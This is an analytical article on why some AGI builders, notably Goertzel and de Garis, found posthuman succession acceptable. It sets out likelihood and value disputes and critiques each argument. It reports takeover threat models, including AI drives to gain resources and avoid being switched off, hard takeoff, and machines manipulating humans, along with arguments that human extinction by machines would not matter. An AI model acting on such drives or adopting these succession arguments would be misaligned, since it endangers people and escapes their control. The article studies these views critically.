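# Cosmist acceptance of posthuman succession among AGI builders

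## Two ways to reject the warning about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and reason across domains at least as well as a human. Some of the people who set out to build one in the 2000s expected it to lead to posthumans, minds far beyond human ability that are either built from scratch or developed from human minds. A few also thought it acceptable, or even good, for posthumans to succeed humanity. In such a succession, other minds take over the leading role on Earth or beyond from humans, whether or not any humans survive. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave the fullest defence of this outlook in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which presents Cosmism as a practical philosophy that values joy, growth and choice for all minds. Hugo de Garis, who was then trying to build an artificial brain in China, used "Cosmist" more narrowly, for someone who favoured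 building godlike machines despite the risk to humanity.

The word "Cosmist" goes back to Russian Cosmism, an intellectual tradition that began with Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian. He believed humanity's common task was to resurrect its dead through science and settle space with them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the schoolteacher who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, belonged to the same tradition and expected humans to change their nature as they spread through space.

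A closer precursor is transhumanism, the movement for overcoming human limits through technology. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) traces the name to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings and that humanity's job was to help the world realise its potential. Huxley made humans the main actors, but also the means to something larger than themselves. On Farman's reading, later transhumanists took this idea to its conclusion and imagined humanity yielding the future to superior machines. Farman treats Goertzel's cosmism as one of several varieties in a divided movement, not as a creed that all transhumanists share.

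### The builders and the institute that warned them

The field that took the name AGI was small, and its members complained that AI research had begun with the aim of making thinking machines but had drifted into writing programs for narrow tasks. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about the original aim under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, but Goertzel learned of this only some years later.

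AGI researchers held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. The following April, Goertzel (2007), in *Announcement*, promised a larger and more formal meeting. This was AGI-08, the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which met at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The organisers of AGI-08 (2008) accepted 49 of 66 submitted papers and counted more than 130 attendees. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, still described the researchers who pursued general AI directly as "a small minority", and counted 111 participants at the AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012.

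More than 60 people also attended a workshop in Memphis on the social and ethical implications of the work. The organisers of AGI-08 thought that futurist gatherings often discussed these implications without enough knowledge of the science, and they wanted a discussion that started from the research. The danger came up at the builders' own workshop, whose listed papers include de Garis's "The Artilect War" and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". Omohundro's paper became a standard source for the argument that AGI would be dangerous by default. He argued that some behaviours help with almost any goal. A machine pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off.

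The best-known warning came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 (MIRI, 2013). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good used the term in 1965 for what would follow once machines became clever enough to make themselves cleverer.

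Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain the reasoning at more length. (Kaj Sotala worked at the institute, so this is a sympathetic account.) They describe two routes by which AGI could gain power. Firms and governments might gradually hand over jobs and decisions because machines do them more cheaply, until nobody could practically take the work back. Or there might be a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AGI to something far superhuman. Sotala and Yampolskiy say this could take a few years; Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had earlier put it at months or less. Either way, machines would have power over humans, which could go badly even if the machines weren't hostile. Yudkowsky wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it can find another use for your atoms. Giving the machine good values would not be simple,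 because nobody has managed to write down what humans value. A machine told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they preferred whatever was easiest to supply.

The institute's answer was Friendly AI, its name for AGI designed to act reliably for human good. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel condensed the warning into the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without such a design is highly likely to cause "an involuntary end to the human race". This is an opponent's wording, and Goertzel conceded that people at the institute put the matter in many different ways. But he knew them well. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and for a while he held the title of Director of Research at the institute.

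### Likelihood and value

A builder who hears this warning and continues may think it is false, believing that AGI will probably not displace or destroy humanity, or that the danger is no worse than with other powerful technologies. This is a likelihood dispute, about how probable the outcome is. A builder can also accept the probability but deny that the outcome would be so bad, which makes the disagreement a value dispute.

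Sotala and Yampolskiy come close to this division when they ask what a person would have to believe in order to ignore AGI risk altogether. They find four candidates, and the person must be confident of at least one:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI poses no major risk even if somebody creates it.
3. Nobody can do much useful work on the problem yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

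The first is awkward for anyone raising money to build AGI. The third is about when to do safety research, and a person can hold it while thinking the danger is real and terrible. That leaves "no major risk", which is a claim about likelihood, and "it would not matter", which is a claim about value.

The arguments for these two beliefs have little in common. Blay Whitby, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite among those who see little risk, observed that the most intelligent people have never consistently ended up with the most authority, and expected computers to augment humans rather than replace them. Whitby's claim is empirical, and Omohundro's argument counts against it to some extent, since it gives a reason why a machine might seek power even though many clever humans don't. Eric Dietrich argued that human extinction would not matter as long as the machines that came after carried on only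 what is good in humanity, because humans often harm other species and hurt one another through child abuse, rape, sexism and racism. Forecasts about takeoff speeds don't bear on this argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much about present humans is worth preserving, and that it should be possible to preserve it without the death of the people now alive. The second point is stronger, because Dietrich's premises, if they are right, support reforming humanity at least as well as they support replacing it.

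A person can reject the warning on both grounds at once, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean. Even Sotala and Yampolskiy, when introducing the "little risk" camp, group authors who see no risk with authors who find the bad consequences acceptable.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The value dispute is partly about what "existential risk" means. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, narrowed "potential" to potential for *desirable* future development. An existential catastrophe occurs when such an outcome actually happens.

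The definition does not mention humans. A mind that people build on Earth originates on Earth, so if machines replaced humanity and went on to live lives as rich as any that humans could have led, neither half of it would clearly apply. In Bostrom's classification of disasters, too, the verdict depends on what the future contains, not on the species of its inhabitants. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, so the permanent survival of people as they are now would count as an existential disaster. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses everything we value.

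One of Bostrom's examples fits less well. Somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom classes this as a "bang", the sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, although the device itself comes from Earth and is highly intelligent. Presumably he assumed that such a machine would carry on nothing of value. If so, the example supports the reading on which value is the criterion, but the 2002 text doesn't state this assumption, and elsewhere it describes an existential risk simply as one that imperils humankind as a whole.

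Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, call a risk existential if it threatens human extinction. By that definition, machines that killed everybody would have caused an existential catastrophe, however splendid their civilisation became. Somebody who welcomes succession can therefore deny without contradiction that it would be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense while admitting that it would be one in theirs.

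### Four outcomes under one name

"Succession" covers futures that most people would judge very differently.

In the mildest version, people choose to become posthuman. Goertzel wrote in the 2010 essay that he would like to become "a transhuman superbeing" and wanted everyone else to have the chance, but did not want anyone forced. If enough people took up the offer, posthuman minds would take over the leading role without anyone having lost anything against their will.

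Humans might instead survive in a lesser position. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters much more whether AGIs obey the law and respect property than whether they share our values. Humans could then live like retirees on the wealth they already hold, while machines did the work and owned most other wealth. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this would last, because machines far cleverer than humans could respect every property right and still talk people into one bad trade after another.

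Humanity might also die out gradually, without being attacked. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected more efficient robots to drive humans extinct by outcompeting them, unless governments taxed the robots to support people. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow a comparison with horses from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, because the wage at which horses could still be employed no longer covered their feed. The comparison is imperfect, since horses owned nothing and could not vote, but it shows how a population can shrink without anyone intending to harm it.

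The last outcome is killing, whether out of hostility or because the machines want the matter for something else.

A builder who says succession would be acceptable might mean only the first of these, or all four. De Garis and Goertzel could both call themselves Cosmists, but they differ a good deal on this.

### A worked illustration

A small sum shows how the two disputes bear on the decision to build. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that other minds displace humans, by any of the four routes. Let *q* be the chance that the successors are then worth having, and *s* the worth of such a future on a scale where the best human future counts as 1. Suppose, generously, that humans who keep the leading role get that best future, and that worthless successors count as 0. Then the value of building is

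(1 − *p*) + *p* · *q* · *s*

| | *p* | *q* | *s* | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the risk, sees no worth in successors | 0.05 | any | 0 | 0.95 |
| Believes in the risk, welcomes succession | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| The same, but good successors are improbable | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 | about 0.50 |
| Believes in the risk, sees no worth in successors | 0.5 | any | 0 | 0.50 |

The first person thinks displacement would be a total loss and gives it a one-in-twenty chance, while the second gives it even odds and looks forward to it. They still arrive at nearly the same expected loss, and both go on building AGI. An observer who knew only that they were building it could not tell whether either person disagrees with the Singularity Institute about how likely displacement is or about how bad it would be.

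Rewriting the sum as 1 − *p*(1 − *qs*) shows why. The expected loss, *p*(1 − *qs*), is the chance of displacement multiplied by how much worse displacement would be. Disputing the likelihood of displacement shrinks the first factor, and disputing its value shrinks the second. Someone who thinks posthumans could achieve far more than humans ever will might set *s* above 1, and if *qs* exceeds 1, a higher chance of displacement makes building look better.

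The third row is the problem for those who welcome succession. They still value good successors at *s* = 0.9, but they have learned that good successors are hard to get, as Yudkowsky came to believe. That puts them in almost the same position as someone who sees no worth in successors at all. *q* is therefore part of both disputes, because it depends on a value judgement about which minds are worth having and on the factual question of how often an AGI project would produce them.

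The sum omits the value of not building AGI, which a real decision would need to include, since other technologies are dangerous too and people keep dying of diseases that AGI might cure. It also omits consent, so a world in which everyone freely chose to become posthuman scores the same as one in which machines killed everyone, if the resulting minds are equally good. Lowering *s* for futures that begin with a massacre would misplace the objection, which is about what the builders may do to other people, not how well the successors live. Goertzel's paraphrase of the warning included the word "involuntary", and a builder who is satisfied with 0.905 is still taking the risk for several billion people who have not agreed to it.

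## Hugo de Garis: building successors that might kill us

Twenty years before the first AGI conference, Hans Moravec described machines as humanity's children and heirs. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote of a "postbiological" future in which cultural change has swept the human race away, though he did not regard this as oblivion. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

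In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade. The first would have roughly the processing power of a reptile, and within about fifty years robots would surpass humanity "in mind and body". In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) put human-level machines at 2040 and superhuman ones at 2050. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, biological humans would first lose their jobs in huge numbers and then live comfortably off an automated economy. The Futurist (1999) called this a "long, idyllic retirement", though Moravec thought humans might end up like pets or the animals in a nature preserve. The retirement would last only as long as governments taxed the robots to pay for it. Many people would leave the human species by moving their minds into computers.

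Moravec welcomed this future because the machines would "share our goals and values", and parents want their children to outdo them. His approval therefore depends on a forecast that the machines will share our values. Machines with quite different values would be our children only in the sense that we had made them. The Singularity Institute's main complaint was that shared values would not come about by themselves.

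Like Moravec, Hugo de Garis thought of the machines as offspring, but he did not count on shared values and expected far more bloodshed. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) compared the two forecasts in a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*. In Moravec's forecast, advanced machines in space leave the Earth alone for a time while their abilities mature. In de Garis's, the people who want to build the machines flee into space, and their opponents pursue them to destroy them.

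### The artilect

De Garis was a builder himself. He grew up in Australia, took his doctorate in Brussels in 1991, and worked for eight years in Japan on an artificial brain. At the time of AGI-08 he was starting the China-Brain Project in Xiamen, which had 3 million RMB and four years to build a brain out of 15,000 neural network modules. He had a computer develop such modules rather than designing them by hand. It repeatedly altered them at random, tested them and kept the best, a method he called evolutionary engineering.

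He had been writing about the dangers for almost as long as he had been in the field. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) wrote in *AI Magazine* that the politics of the next century would probably center on whether humans or machines were to be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject. His word for such a machine was "artilect", short for artificial intellect. A year later, in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, published in a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) asked, but did not answer, whether humanity might even have a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution".

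De Garis's AGI-08 paper, *The Artilect War*, shares its title with his 2005 book and begins with the hardware. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bit operations a second. A hand-held object contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would perform 10³⁹ operations a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10⁴⁰. That is a trillion trillion times the figure for the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² operations a second.

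De Garis arrived at one bit per atom by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to about 2020. No such hand-held device existed in 2020. He recognised that heat is a further obstacle. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an ordinary computer erasing 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He therefore assumed reversible computing, which in principle avoids this heat because it never erases information.

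Even if the hardware worked, the calculation would show only that it was fast. A pocket calculator running a trillion times faster would still only do arithmetic. De Garis concedes this when he writes that the best supercomputers of his day were close to 10¹⁶ operations a second and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience, with the help of molecular-scale instruments, to supply what was missing. His conclusion is therefore that an artilect would be godlike if somebody found out how to make it intelligent, but his abstract omits this condition.

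The moral problem arises far below 10⁴⁰, however, because a machine only somewhat better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering could already be dangerous to them.

### Three camps

De Garis predicted that people would divide over whether to build artilects, with Cosmists in favour and Terrans against. A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

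The Cyborgs' plan is a voluntary form of succession, and some of them hoped it would make the quarrel unnecessary. De Garis thought this naive. In a draft of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), he argues that the plan could succeed only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, which it would not. He also doubted that much of the person would survive, because with a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry in the skull, the original brain would do only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the thinking. He imagines a mother who has such circuitry added to her newborn's brain, and argues that she has in effect killed the child and is now holding an "artilect in human disguise".

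This argument uses processing speed as a measure of identity, which is questionable. Most of a person's memories and attachments might remain even if a great deal of other thinking went on around them. But de Garis saw no point in going through the intermediate stages if a human who becomes an artilect is soon lost in the additions. He would rather build an artilect from scratch and regard it as his child.

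### The Cosmist case

The AGI-08 paper lists six arguments for building artilects. Only some of them are reasons to think that succession would be good.

| Argument | What de Garis claims | Does it favour succession, or only predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Big picture | Humans live about 80 years in a universe billions of years old; artilects could explore and understand it | Favours |
| Scientific religion | Cosmism offers awe and purpose without superstition | Favours, for the believer |
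| Building gods | Humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to a higher form of being | Favours |
| Human striving | Curiosity is in our genes, so people will build artilects | Predicts |
| Economic momentum | Artificial brains will become the world's largest industry, too big to stop | Predicts |
| Military momentum | Neither China nor the United States can let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons | Predicts |

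De Garis made a similar distinction in the 2001 draft. He called the economic and military arguments "passive" because they would have their effect whether or not any Cosmist made them, and he counted human striving among the "active" arguments. By 2008, though, his argument from human striving was that artilects are inevitable because people will choose to build them, which is also a prediction.

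De Garis thought the big picture argument was the strongest of the six. But if humans don't matter because they are tiny and short-lived beside the galaxies, an artilect as large as an asteroid doesn't matter much either. He adds that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity disappeared. Presumably it wouldn't give a damn if nobody built artilects either, yet he calls that outcome a "cosmic tragedy". He needs a different premise, that minds are worth more the more they can understand and do. Some of his Cosmists value one artilect at a trillion trillion humans, which is also the ratio between his two processing speeds. He gives no argument for converting operations per second into moral worth at that rate or any other.

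De Garis makes the case better with a story in the draft. An alien with godlike powers visits the Earth three billion years ago, when only bacteria exist, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. As a result, there will be no plants, no animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most people will feel that something of great value was lost, even though the rise of larger creatures was, as de Garis says, "no picnic for the bacteria". Humans who refuse to build artilects would be in the alien's position, preventing achievements as far above the Ninth Symphony as the symphony is above a bacterium.

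The story shows that a world can be worse for lacking minds that never came to exist, but it is much less persuasive that creating such minds justifies the loss of existing lives. As far as anyone knows, nothing can be good or bad from a bacterium's point of view, so the bacteria that were eaten did not lose anything they cared about, whereas billions of people would. Bacteria also survived the arrival of larger organisms and still live everywhere, including inside them, so if the comparison shows anything about humans, it points towards coexistence. Finally, we can call the alien's act a tragedy because we have heard the symphony, but de Garis admits that humans are "too dumb to know" what the artilects' equivalent would be. In that case we also can't tell whether the artilects would produce one or would merely be very powerful.

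The other two arguments of this kind are mostly about the builders' feelings. De Garis, who rejected traditional religion, describes Cosmism as a faith that a scientist could hold, and compares the artilect to a pyramid that its makers would leave behind when they died. These arguments probably explain why he kept working, but they give a Terran no reason to agree.

### The argument from inevitability

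If nobody could stop artilects from being built, they would probably be built, which matters to the likelihood dispute but not to the value dispute. Death is inevitable too, and few people conclude from this that it is good. Inevitability also isn't a reason to help build artilects. If others will build them regardless, any one builder's work is either unnecessary or makes them arrive sooner, and a builder who thinks the outcome may be terrible needs some other reason to speed it up.

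The three predictions also vary in strength. The one based on curiosity is the weakest, because it implies that people do everything they are able to do. One of de Garis's correspondents pointed out that several nations had recently called for a ban on cloning research. The one based on economic momentum is more plausible. Once millions of people earn their living from artificial brains, the heads of the companies will resist any limit. De Garis, who had met such men at the World Economic Forum in Davos, expected them to make their products "warm and fuzzy" to calm the public. These efforts would make a ban harder to impose, but not impossible.

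The military argument is the best of them. Two rival states may both prefer a world without intelligent weapons and still build them, each fearing that the other will. Secrecy makes this worse because neither can check what the other is doing. This explains how a civilisation could produce its successors without anyone wanting them. But a Terran could accept the whole argument, and would then conclude that the rivalry has to end. De Garis drew this conclusion in 1990, when he wrote that the artilect question was by itself a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government, which could enforce a ban.

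His position on this is not consistent. He said that he was raising the alarm so that humanity could choose to stop the Cosmists, which makes sense only if stopping them is possible. The war he predicted makes the same assumption, because it begins when the Terrans try. In his reply to a reader who called him a hypocrite, he gave a more careful version: research would end only if public opposition were strong enough to create a police state that could search private homes. This is a claim about what stopping would cost, and it leaves people with a decision to make. (The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a later advocate of succession, has also relied on inevitability.)

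### The Terran case and the war

The AGI-08 paper also gives the Terrans six arguments. The main one is the preservation of the species, since artilects might come to regard humans as pests. The fourth is unpredictable complexity, which is why nobody could rule this out. An engineer who evolves a circuit sees how well it performs but not how it works. De Garis said that he usually didn't try to understand his own modules, because there were too many of them and each was too complicated. A brain made of such modules can pass every test and then do something nobody expected, and an artilect that keeps modifying itself will no longer be the machine its makers tested. For the same reason, he rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human. Engineers could write those laws into a robot's brain only if they understood it well enough.

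This point is oddly placed among the opponents' arguments, since it is an expert's description of his own method. It is also the strongest argument in the paper on either side. It shows that the makers of artilects could not honestly promise that their creations wouldn't be hostile, though it doesn't show that they would be. The same argument applies to any method that rewards good performance without revealing what produces it.

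Two more of the six are fear of difference and rejection of the Cyborgs. These are mainly predictions of how people would feel, and de Garis called fear of difference "more irrational" than the wish to preserve the species. The fifth is the charge that Cosmists are risking other people's lives. The last is about timing. The Terrans can't win once artilects exist, so they have to attack before then, and the Cosmists, foreseeing this, will arm themselves in advance.

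De Garis expects the war to grow out of unease about household robots that become more intelligent every year. In his scenario, political parties form around the issue, somebody assassinates the head of a brain-building company, and others burn down robot factories. The Terrans then seize the world government that he expects to exist by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have prepared for the attack. He estimates the death toll by extrapolating from earlier wars. The Napoleonic Wars killed about a million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second 50 to 100 million, so he expects a major war late in this century to kill billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

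Three wars are very little evidence for a trend, and de Garis picked them because they were the largest. At most, the trend can be used to estimate how many people such a war would kill if it happened. His claim that it will happen depends on his reasoning about a first strike and on the world dividing into hostile camps. His own observations count against such a division. The audiences he asked to vote usually split near the middle, but he noticed that most people, like him, felt strongly both ways. People who are torn between two positions don't readily kill for one of them, though they might change once the machines were in their homes.

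In this forecast, humans go to war with one another over how bad succession would be, and the war could kill billions before a single artilect exists. Extermination by artilects is a separate danger, which de Garis considered worse because some humans would probably survive a war with one another. He did not estimate the probability of extermination, but in one reply he wrote that the chance "may be remote" and that nobody could exclude it.

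### Gambling with other people's lives

The Terrans' fifth argument, "Cosmist Inconsideration", is that if Cosmists build artilects and the artilects turn on their makers, everybody else may die too, without ever having agreed to take the risk. In the draft, de Garis has an imaginary Terran tell the Cosmists that the danger is "not just your affair alone". The objection doesn't depend on what artilects are worth, so it would hold even if they were as magnificent as de Garis hoped. Similarly, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, and most people would not change their minds if the five were geniuses.

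De Garis states the charge in the AGI-08 paper but does not reply to it. He gives partial answers elsewhere. In the oldest, from 1990, he suggested transporting the Cosmists to some faraway planet, where they could build their artilects and "suffer the consequences". This is the right kind of answer, because it tries to confine the danger to those who have accepted it, but it fails because the artilects could come back, as de Garis himself pointed out.

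Another answer is that there is still time. In 2001 de Garis thought near-human machines were decades away, and that robots would meanwhile take over a lot of boring and dangerous work. He argued that it was too early to stop, and that humanity could decide when the machines began to look threatening. But by his own account, economic and military momentum will make stopping hardest at that point, so continuing to build until then makes it much harder for the people who have to decide to choose to stop.

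His main answer was that he had warned the public. He argued that builders see what is coming long before the public does, so they have a duty to say so, and the public can then choose for itself. This is more than most builders offered, and it answers an accusation of secrecy, but not the Terran objection, because telling people about a risk is different from getting their permission to impose it. De Garis never proposed a vote that would bind him, or said what result would make him give up his work.

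De Garis came closest to facing the question of consent when he asked himself whether he would continue if he were *certain* that billions of people would die. He wrote that the "cold Cosmist side" of him would go on, while the other side found the idea "totally repulsive", and that he would have to learn to live with the dilemma. He has no rebuttal on consent and seems to have half agreed with his accusers.

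### Where de Garis stood

For about ten years de Garis presented both cases without taking a side, until friends told him it was hypocritical to demand a choice from humanity that he would not make himself. He then chose the Cosmist side. "Publicly I'm Terran", he wrote in the draft, because he was raising the alarm, but "Privately I'm Cosmist". He wrote that the extinction of humanity would be the "worst calamity in human history", but that never building artilects would be "an even greater tragedy". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asked in the same pages whether his own work made him a monster. A recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants used to wake him.

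At AGI-08, in front of other builders, de Garis was more guarded and called himself "highly ambivalent". His view had hardly changed, since he is ambivalent on almost every page of the draft.

De Garis therefore did not reject the warning about AGI as unlikely. He thought a war almost certain, expected artilects to surpass humans completely if anyone built them, and believed that nobody could guarantee their goodwill. His disagreement was about value. He agreed that the loss of humanity would be terrible, but held that a permanent Terran victory would be worse. Such a victory would be a "crunch" in Bostrom's sense only if the development it prevented was desirable, and, as the story of the bacteria shows, de Garis could not tell whether it would be.

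De Garis retired from Xiamen in 2010 to study mathematics and physics (Danaylov 2012, *Hugo de Garis on AI*). In an interview after Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* appeared, he said that he and Goertzel had "essentially the same vision", in which humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to artilects. He said they differed over politics, because Goertzel expected the change to be peaceful and he expected it to kill billions. De Garis's description of a shared vision leaves out Goertzel's wish that nobody be forced to become posthuman. The two men knew each other well and had edited a journal issue on artificial brains together. *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel 2013) reprinted two interviews with de Garis and one conducted by him, mostly from the online magazine *H+*.

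By mid-2026 de Garis was still torn over whether anyone should build artilects. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, a summary of a ninety-minute interview with him, describes him as impressed by current AI systems, which he treats almost as intellectual companions. He doubts that humans can guarantee lasting control over machines that improve themselves.

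## Ben Goertzel's Cosmist Manifesto (2010)

De Garis expected the development of artilects to lead to billions of deaths, but he worked on them anyway. Ben Goertzel hoped for much the same outcome but thought people could reach it by choice. *A Cosmist Manifesto* is his fullest account of why that outcome was worth reaching, and it gives a limited answer to people who would rather stay behind.

### From blog posts to book

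Goertzel was a central figure in the small AGI field in 2010. At the time, he led OpenCog, ran two companies and sat on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation he had previously chaired. In his CV, Goertzel (2021) lists a 1989 doctorate in mathematics and the founding of the AGI conference series.

Goertzel (2010) recalls that *A Cosmist Manifesto* began in mid-2009 as a few pages of notes on technology and philosophy. The notes grew into a series of blog posts, most of which he drafted in a few 18-hour days and then revised over several months. Under the opening post, Goertzel's *What Is Cosmism?* (2009), a reader asked whether the name came from the Russians, from de Garis or from neither. In the book, he calls both earlier uses "generally harmonious" with his own, though not identical. He rejected "transhumanism" and "posthumanism" for the title because they focus on humanity,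 which "didn't feel right".

Humanity+ Press had the book on sale by July 2010, when Giulio Prisco (2010) wrote in *Book Review* that he did not disagree with a single word of it. Prisco was not a neutral reader, since he had drafted the "Ten Cosmist Convictions" near the front of the book. He originally wrote them for a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and extended them. According to the convictions, humans will merge with technology, move their minds into computers, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead, as Fedorov had wanted. Some people will remain human with many more options, while others "grow into new forms of intelligence far beyond the human domain".

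Prisco added a note that he meant "will" as a statement of intention, not of inevitability. De Garis had relied heavily on the claim that somebody would build artilects whatever he did. Somebody who says "we want to do this" can't use that excuse and has to show that the goal is worth wanting.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel's case for wanting posthuman succession depends on three values, which he defines in terms of patterns. A pattern is a representation of something as something simpler. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. Goertzel stresses that the old patterns should expand and improve, so constantly replacing them does not count as growth. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, an idea he takes from the psychologist Paulhan, who wrote about a century earlier that happiness is the feeling of increasing order. A mind feels joy when a pattern it expects or looks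 for appears, which unites the mind with its experience. Pain is the feeling of decreasing unity.

Choice is harder to define, because Goertzel thinks free will as most people imagine it is an illusion. He borrows a weaker notion, "natural autonomy", from the philosopher Henrik Walter. Under this definition, an action is a person's own if very slightly different circumstances could have led to a different action, if it makes sense given what came before it, and if the person identifies with it on reflection.

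Goertzel writes that growth and joy could exist "in a Cosmos without individuals", but that choice requires individual minds. Total joy and growth in the universe can rise while any particular person loses everything, so any protection these values give a person must come from choice.

Goertzel's definition of joy also counts against people who want to stay as they are. He defines joy as a feeling of *increase*, so he holds that "Stasis is not the path to joy" and expects more joy from lives that keep developing than from "more of the same". People who lived contentedly in one way for a thousand years would still make friends and learn things, so by this definition they would have some joy, but always less than minds that kept outgrowing themselves. A reader who thinks contentment is worth as much as progress will disagree with Goertzel before AGI enters the argument.

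### Why create transhuman minds?

In the chapter "The Prospect of Transhuman Artificial Intelligence", Goertzel ranks superhuman AI far above every other coming technology. He thought it might arrive within a few decades, conceivably within ten years, and almost certainly this century. He planned to combine several learning algorithms, each tied to a different kind of memory, in one program that would control both characters in virtual worlds and physical robots. People would teach it much as they teach a child, but it would develop beyond the level of an adult. Its makers would probably understand it quite well at first, but they would not after it had improved itself for a while. Goertzel writes that "we don't know and we can't know" what it would then mean for humans.

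Goertzel asks why anyone should build minds beyond human understanding when narrow AI programs could cure diseases and do most of the chores. He answers that life isn't only about oneself. He argues that helping these minds "to come into existence" has intrinsic value, just as helping other humans does, because they will have growth and joy beyond human capacity.

Building a transhuman mind differs from helping a hungry man, however, because the man goes hungry if nobody helps him, while a mind that is never built doesn't exist to go without anything. One can still think a universe with such minds is better than one without them, as de Garis's story of the alien and the bacteria suggests, but this is a weaker reason than the comparison with helping people implies.

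Goertzel deals with the danger in a few lines. He writes that growth always brings risk because it leads into the unknown, and that Cosmists should manage the risk rather than avoid it out of fear. He follows this with the book's best-known line, "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!", but adds in the next sentence that the builders should first design the machine "with proper values in mind". In a later chapter, on building "gods", he writes that much more study is needed before anyone knows whether this is the best thing to do, and that Cosmism "doesn't advocate jumping rashly into such an enterprise". The slogan alone makes him sound more reckless than he was, although he doesn't say in the book how much study would be enough or who would judge.

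Goertzel gives a more careful argument in "The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies", where he asks whether people should put the survival of the species before gambles on new technology. He concedes that if a benevolent central committee decided which technologies to develop and how fast, it would almost surely make sense to handle the powerful ones very differently. But no such committee exists, and many uncoordinated groups are at work, a good number of them for military purposes. He therefore finds a "strong (though not unassailable)" case for moving quickly towards beneficial uses before somebody else develops destructive ones. He also asks "Do we need an AI babysitter?", raising an extreme version of the argument in which humans are too unreliable to handle their own inventions and need benevolent AGIs to manage them.

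De Garis used military rivalry to predict that artilects would be built, whereas Goertzel uses it as a reason to hurry, which needs more support. His reasoning works if a builder's AGI is more likely to be beneficial than a rival's, and if the builder's hurrying doesn't make rivals hurry too. Every builder is inclined to believe that his own AGI meets the first condition. The second is doubtful, because when one group demonstrates a success, all the others learn that it can be done.

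This argument is about which course is less dangerous and doesn't depend on what successors are worth, so someone who thought human extinction the worst possible event could accept it. In the same chapter, Goertzel describes existential risks as "things that threaten the survival of the species", a narrower definition than Bostrom's, and calls watching for them "a worthy pursuit". He gives his views about the value of successors a few pages later.

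### Does Cosmism advocate human extinction?

Goertzel uses this question as the title of his next chapter, and his answer is no. He admits that joy, growth and choice could exist without humans, but says that humans don't contradict these values and that getting rid of them by force would be "a rather strong violation of the value of choice". He wants humans to choose to transform themselves into something more joyful, and he opposes forcing this on those who decline, whom he calls "legacy humans". Dietrich, by contrast, argued in *After The Humans Are Gone* that nothing better could happen to people, or to other life on Earth, than for us to build intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction".

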